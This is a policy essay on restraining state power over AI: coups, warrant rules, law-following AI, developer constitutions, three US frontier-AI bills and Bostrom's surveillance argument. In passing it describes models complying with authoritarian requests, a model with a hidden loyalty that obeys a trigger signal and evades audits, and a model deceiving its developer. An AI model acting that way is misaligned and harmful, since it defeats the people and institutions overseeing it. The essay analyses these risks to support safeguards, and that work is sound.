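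He described the number as guesswork, and there is no good way to improve on it. Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so there is no record of how often they succeed. There is plenty of data on ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but those depended on the human cooperation that AI is supposed to replace. The rarity of coups in mature democracies is reassuring, but it may mislead because it reflects the loyalty of human soldiers.

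The lack of precedent should limit anyone's confidence that the probability is high, though it doesn't make the probability low. The claim that AI can replace people who might refuse orders has some experimental support, since models carried out many more dishonest instructions than human agents did. There is much less evidence that the resulting power could spread worldwide, and none that it could last for centuries. A person can accept the first claim and support safeguards against an AI-enabled coup while doubting that any regime would be permanent.

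Safeguards have risks of their own. Caplan warns that fear of another catastrophe could persuade people to accept a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Similarly, putting all advanced AI development under one authority could reduce the pressure on companies to neglect safety, but it would also create exclusive access to the technology, which makes a coup easier. 80,000 Hours points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies could prevent a chief executive from seizing power but also make it easier for an official to do so.

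## The case for building constitutional limits into AI governance

Nobody has to expect a robot coup or a thousand-year dictatorship to want legal limits on how the state uses AI. The argument for such limits rests on more modest claims:

1. The cost of surveillance and the need for people's cooperation used to limit what a state could do to its citizens, alongside the law.
2. AI lowers the cost and reduces the need for cooperation.
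3. Existing law does not fully replace the protection that is disappearing.
4. That protection was worth having.
5. Governments should therefore restore it deliberately, through the rules they make for AI.

Supporters of constitutional limits have to show that the old obstacles to surveillance protected something valuable, such as the freedom to organise against a government. People often leave out this step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because high costs also protected burglars from the police and nobody proposes to restore that protection.

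| Critic | What the critic rejects | Evidence on the critic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who doubts that officials' consciences restrained much | That the need for cooperation limited the state | The CIA opened mail illegally for two decades |
| A sceptic about AI | That AI changes much | Software makes errors, institutions adopt it slowly, and frightened people hide their views from it |
| An optimist about courts | That the law leaves a large gap | *Chatrie* protects even two hours of location data |
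| A supporter of stronger policing | That the old protection was worth having | Car theft fell by about 11 percent where police installed plate readers |
| Someone who fears companies, catastrophes or rival states more | That governments should restore the limits, even if everything else is true | Power that the state gives up may go to someone worse |

The case for constitutional limits is only slightly weaker if officials rarely refused orders on grounds of conscience, because cheap surveillance weakens the old limits anyway. People who trust the courts to restrain surveillance have a good argument when an agency demands data from a company, but no Supreme Court ruling restricts how the agency analyses data it already holds lawfully. The objection that is hardest to answer is that constitutional limits would do more harm than good, even if all the claims about history, technology and law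 are true.

### Bans and warrant rules

The most direct remedy is a statute limiting what agencies may do with the data they hold. It could follow the German Constitutional Court's principle that police need a stronger reason for a search that reveals more about people who aren't suspected of anything. An American version might let an agent look up one suspect's plate number freely, require a warrant before software combines that person's movements, purchases and messages into a profile, and ban searches that rank the whole population by politics or religion.

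Congress has regulated the linking of records before. Under a 1988 law, federal agencies that match databases to check who qualifies for benefits need a written agreement, and they must let people contest a match before cutting off payments. The law exempts matches made for foreign counterintelligence or for investigations of named suspects.

A rule against "AI analysis" would be hard to define. It might cover a spell-checker and miss a database query that uses no machine learning, even though the police in Xinjiang needed only simple written rules to decide whom to detain. A rule about what a search returns would be harder to evade. For example, a statute could require a judge's approval whenever a search returns personal information about people the agency had no individual reason to suspect. That would cover Flock's three-shops prompt, whatever software runs it. It would also cover a search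 for every phone near a bombing, so it would need an emergency exception with a deadline for seeking a judge's approval.

Warrants work only if judges have time to read the applications. If a model can draft a convincing application in seconds, an agency could file 1,000 a day. If a court split them among ten judges and each application took 20 minutes, every judge would have more than 33 hours of reading a day, so the judges would end up skimming. A secret legal interpretation could also leave a statute's limits with little effect, as one did for phone records after 2006. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring agencies to publish their interpretations, though a later Congress could repeal the requirement.

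### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. This would add a restraint on the system that carries out an order to the restraint that statutes place on the official who gives it. The agents would comply with a broad body of law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Nobody would have to translate statutes into computer code, because language models can already read and reason about them.

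The proposal borrows from how the law treats human agents. Employees who commit a crime on their employer's orders are normally guilty of it themselves. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, developed on the assumption that agents have "an independent obligation to follow the law", in the words of O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Without that obligation, an employer could profit from illegal acts by having someone else commit them. Software has no legal duties of its own, so O'Keefe and colleagues would impose some directly on AI agents.

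O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving it any government power. Waiting until afterwards would be risky because the threat of prison does not deter software. Buyers also may not insist on safety on their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody had a credible way to make them safe, and observes that the prediction has not come true.

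Imagine a president's aide tells a tax agency's AI system to audit 4,000 people because they signed a petition. A law-following system would check whether a human official could lawfully do this, conclude that the audits would punish protected speech, and refuse. The aide could still look for human staff to open the audits by hand, but that would take months and require many willing people, any of whom might leak the plan. The refusal would restore some of the obstacles that existed before AI could do this work, though the abuse would still be possible.

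The petition case is easy because the order is plainly illegal. An order to analyse purchased location records is much harder to judge, because the courts have not ruled and good lawyers disagree. If the system refused everything that might be illegal, it would obstruct a lot of legitimate work. If it went ahead whenever the government had a legal argument, it would have helped with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. If it accepted the opinion of the president's lawyers, presidents would control the limits on their own power. One compromise is to let the system take steps that someone can undo, such as preparing an analysis that nobody may use yet, and make it wait for a judge's ruling before doing anything irreversible.

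Law-following AI would obey unjust laws too. In a country where criticising the ruler is a crime, it would refuse to help the critics. *Blind Refusal* found that current models already refuse most requests to get around bad rules. The proposal doesn't require an AI to carry out every lawful order, so a developer could add other grounds for refusing. But a leader who controls the legislature could legalise a seizure of power before ordering it.

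In a comment exchange under the earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, the post's author explains that AI needs to follow only a defined set of laws, because following all of them seems "both hard and unnecessary". A sceptic replies that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of an AI that serves everybody's preferences, but an AI that serves a head of state may be following the preferences that the law has to restrain.

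The largest gap concerns surveillance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. An officer may lawfully read one stranger's public posts. If no law forbids reading everybody's, a law-following AI could do that too. Law-following AI can therefore enforce limits on surveillance only after legislators or judges create them.

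### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, goes beyond legal compliance and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution's comparison of this refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters, and its statement that the rule holds "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic reasons that seizures of power have needed the help of many people, and it wants the model's refusal to act as a check on them, as people's refusal used to.

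Claude judges whether power is legitimate by how someone is gaining it, whether courts or voters could still take it away, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic acknowledges that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change in ways that encourage them. So Claude could refuse to help a leader who had legalised a coup, while an AI that only followed the law might help.

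OpenAI relies more on naming particular harms. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists things OpenAI's models should never facilitate, including genocide, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

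A list of prohibited uses is more predictable than a test of legitimacy, but officials can evade it by denying that their project counts as mass surveillance. A test of legitimacy is harder to evade this way, but the model would have to make political judgements that people would dispute. After a disputed election, for instance, two candidates might each ask the model for help stopping the other from seizing power illegitimately.

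These documents also differ from a constitution in the ordinary sense. A Lawfare article objects that a constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's text does not set out to do. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls the text an alignment tool, a way of shaping a model's behaviour, and says it creates no legal liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic leaves open who is in charge of amending it. A company under pressure could therefore delete the passage on illegitimate power, and no court could stop it.

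The texts may not cover the models that matter most here. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Armies and intelligence agencies are among the customers most likely to want specialised models. OpenAI applies its red lines to all deployments, but it made a deal with the Pentagon four months after publishing that version of them. If the deal allows all lawful uses, it could conflict with the red line on mass surveillance, because some mass surveillance is lawful.

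### Audits, several suppliers and equal access

A model with a secret loyalty could follow its published rules perfectly until it received a signal. Auditors can't find the signal by guessing. If the signal were an exact phrase of six words from a list of 2,000, there would be 64 billion billion possibilities, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 2,000 years. Auditors would have to look for evidence in the training data or the model's internal workings, and confirm that the model an agency runs is the one they examined. A company can refuse them this access, and so can a government if the model is classified.

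Buying critical systems from several suppliers helps only if an order needs every system to comply. The best models in Hall's tests complied with about 9 percent of authoritarian requests. If an unlawful order had to pass through three models that each failed independently at that rate, it would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0007). If an official could use whichever model complied, the chance would be about 25 percent, almost three times as high as with a single supplier.

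Real models resemble one another, so a disguise that fooled one would often fool the others, which would bring both results closer to 9 percent. Still, the calculation shows why competition did not protect the public in the Pentagon dispute, since the military needed only one willing company. Requiring several models to agree would be slower and more expensive, and it would let any supplier block a lawful order, which the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting to do. These drawbacks are easier to justify for mass arrests than for missile defence.

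Legislatures and courts also need capable AI if they are to check an executive that has it. For example, they could use it to review the logs of 12 million Flock searches. At about 50 tokens per search, a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens could read all the logs for $60 and pick out the searches with no proper reason. Human review at ten seconds per search and $50 an hour would cost about $1.7 million.

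EFF got those logs through public records laws, but federal agencies rarely disclose anything similar. A law on equal access would therefore have to cover agencies' query logs as well as the models, which are easier to share. It should give the minority party in Congress its own right to see the logs, since a majority loyal to the president may prefer not to look.

### Whether safety requires surveillance

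All these proposals treat the state as the danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives a reason to fear a state that does too little surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

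The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce something like this, which will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless we leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which police can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy a city if they could. He does not claim to know the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can be confident it is false.

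Ordinary policing would fail in a world where bombs were easy to make. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 attackers among eight billion people, and a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI reviews the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond when it detects something suspicious. He presents this as an illustration of what such a world might require and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power.

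Critics argue that the remedy could itself be catastrophic. Caplan's warning about world government applies here, since a state able to prevent every secret crime could also stop its opponents from ever meeting in secret. The economist Robin Hanson adds that a world government could make a single fatal mistake for everyone, whereas separate countries seldom all make the same mistake.

The risk of a devastating attack has to be weighed together with the risk of permanent tyranny. If total surveillance halved a 5 percent risk of attack but brought a 3 percent risk of tyranny, the combined risk would rise from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent. If the risk of attack were 20 percent, the same system would reduce the combined risk to about 13 percent. Nobody knows the real figures. Building the system early is harder to justify, because the public would lose its privacy at once and benefit only if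 someone later invented a weapon capable of such an attack.

Watching everyone is also rarely the only option. Bostrom lists restricting dangerous technologies among the possible responses. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track without reading anyone's messages. Training the most advanced AI takes data centres that only a few companies can afford, so a government can inspect those companies and leave the public alone. Inspection will work less well as training becomes cheaper, and it does little about capable models that people have already downloaded. But for now, the option of inspecting companies means that fear of dangerous AI doesn't justify mass surveillance of citizens.

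Even so, inspecting companies gives officials new power. A safety law expands state power least if officials monitor developers instead of the public, someone independent of the president can overturn officials' decisions, emergency orders expire, and outsiders can see how officials use their authority.

### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft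 from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current versions.

| Bill | Main powers for the executive | Who tests the models | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Independent organisations | In the July text, orders that expire, a hearing and court review |
| MONITOR | Approve or refuse advanced models before release | Independent organisations | Testers outside the government |
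| SAFE AI | Set safety standards, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow, order emergency halts | Government evaluators inside companies | A promise of due process |

FRONTIER gives the executive the least power. It sets no binding federal safety standards, though its emergency orders would also cover models a company uses only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes. In the July version, the company gets a hearing at which the commerce secretary must justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would last up to 90 days and be renewable. Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten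 years.

Expiry dates protect companies only if renewal is difficult. A secretary who could renew an order every 90 days with the same evidence could effectively make a ban permanent. The hearing and the courts therefore matter more than the expiry date.

The July bill also provides for disclosure. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a public registry, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and a yearly check on the private auditors by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for leaving verification to private organisations and letting the government intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. That keeps officials out of most decisions, but private auditors have reason to go easy on companies that choose and pay them.

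MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, so the government could stop a model without declaring an emergency. The Anthropic dispute shows how a president might abuse this power. Judge Lin could infer the government's motive because officials had revealed it in public announcements and a memo. If Anthropic had needed a licence for its next model, officials could have delayed the application for months and cited safety, which would have left much less evidence of motive. Fixed deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would make such abuse harder.

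SAFE AI would give the executive branch the most power. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them even internally, which would address the danger of company executives secretly having much better AI than everyone else. But the executive branch would see the strongest systems before Congress or the courts did. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and a small difference between two companies' limits could decide which one leads the industry.

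The bill's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs says the bill's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected in November that nobody had specified what evidence would meet that standard. A vague standard is useful when a threat is new, but it makes an order hard to challenge. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months.

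The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a less prominent proposal, has a check that any of the three could adopt. The official who orders a shutdown would have to send Congress a report explaining the decision and identifying the actions ordered and the company affected. The company could appeal. These reports would help Congress notice if the orders repeatedly affected the president's critics.

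These bills should be compared with the power the government already exercises informally. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's "voluntary" AI framework already amounts to a licensing regime, although an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any intent to create one. Hashim and colleagues similarly see MONITOR as formalising what the administration already does. A president who controls releases through informal pressure faces no deadlines, hearings or duty to publish reasons. A statute could reduce that power by defining it, much as the 1978 surveillance act required presidents to seek court approval for wiretaps.

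State laws are another check, because a president who captured the federal regulator would not control state regulators. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

The bills' main weakness on surveillance is that they regulate developers. None of the powers Hashim and colleagues describe would stop an agency from buying location records and analysing them with an approved model. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a "critical safety incident" means stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or a model deceiving its developer. An agency that profiled millions of citizens with a model working as intended would not obviously fit any of these. Congress could fill part of the gap by requiring developers to report any government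 request to remove a safeguard against surveillance, and by barring the new regulator from passing users' data to the police.

### Whether companies are the greater danger

Many people would apply these limits to companies first. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed on social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves. The industry has noticed the concern about its power. When OpenAI rewrote its principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question", where AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across the board. But principles that a company writes for itself are still self-regulation.

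The objection shows that limits on government are not a complete answer. An AI company's chief executive with a secretly loyal model could ignore the Fourth Amendment, and only a state with real authority over AI companies could inspect the model. But this does not justify letting the state use AI on citizens as it likes, because a legislature can let it inspect data centres without letting it profile the population.

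Limits on the state also restrain companies to some extent, because companies sell it data and surveillance tools. Data brokers would lose government customers if agencies were banned from buying commercial data, and companies that supply face recognition would lose business if police needed a judge's approval to search a crowd. Where the powers of states and companies differ, the state's are usually worse for the individual, since a company can sell a person's data or close an account but can't jail anyone without the government's help.

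### Whether restraint helps criminals and rival states

The objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to crime. A warrant rule still lets police use AI on people they have reason to suspect, which most Americans told YouGov they would accept. Police also don't need a record of everyone's movements to fight car theft, the best-supported use of plate readers.

Some crimes would still go unsolved. When a murder has no suspect, police want to search everybody's data, and a judge will sometimes refuse or take too long. Terrorist plots raise the same problem with more lives at risk. Supporters of limits should admit this, as they do for the warrants that police already need to enter homes. If criminals got weapons like those in Bostrom's example, the harm from limits might become too great to accept.

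Most of what would help a country against a rival state's army has little to do with watching its own citizens. A ban on profiling Americans would not slow the development of better models, drones or defences against hacking, and agencies could still spy on foreign governments. Requiring AI weapons to follow the law is more likely to put a country at a disadvantage, since a system that stopped to consider an order that might be illegal could lose a battle. But the laws of war already bind human soldiers in the same way, and armies accept some disadvantage as a result.

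Domestic surveillance brings one competitive benefit. Police contracts helped Chinese companies develop commercial software, probably by giving them access to government data. A democracy that refuses to give companies its street video may therefore have a weaker face recognition industry. That loss is modest, and the refusal offers some protection against the authoritarian surveillance that makes a rival like China frightening.
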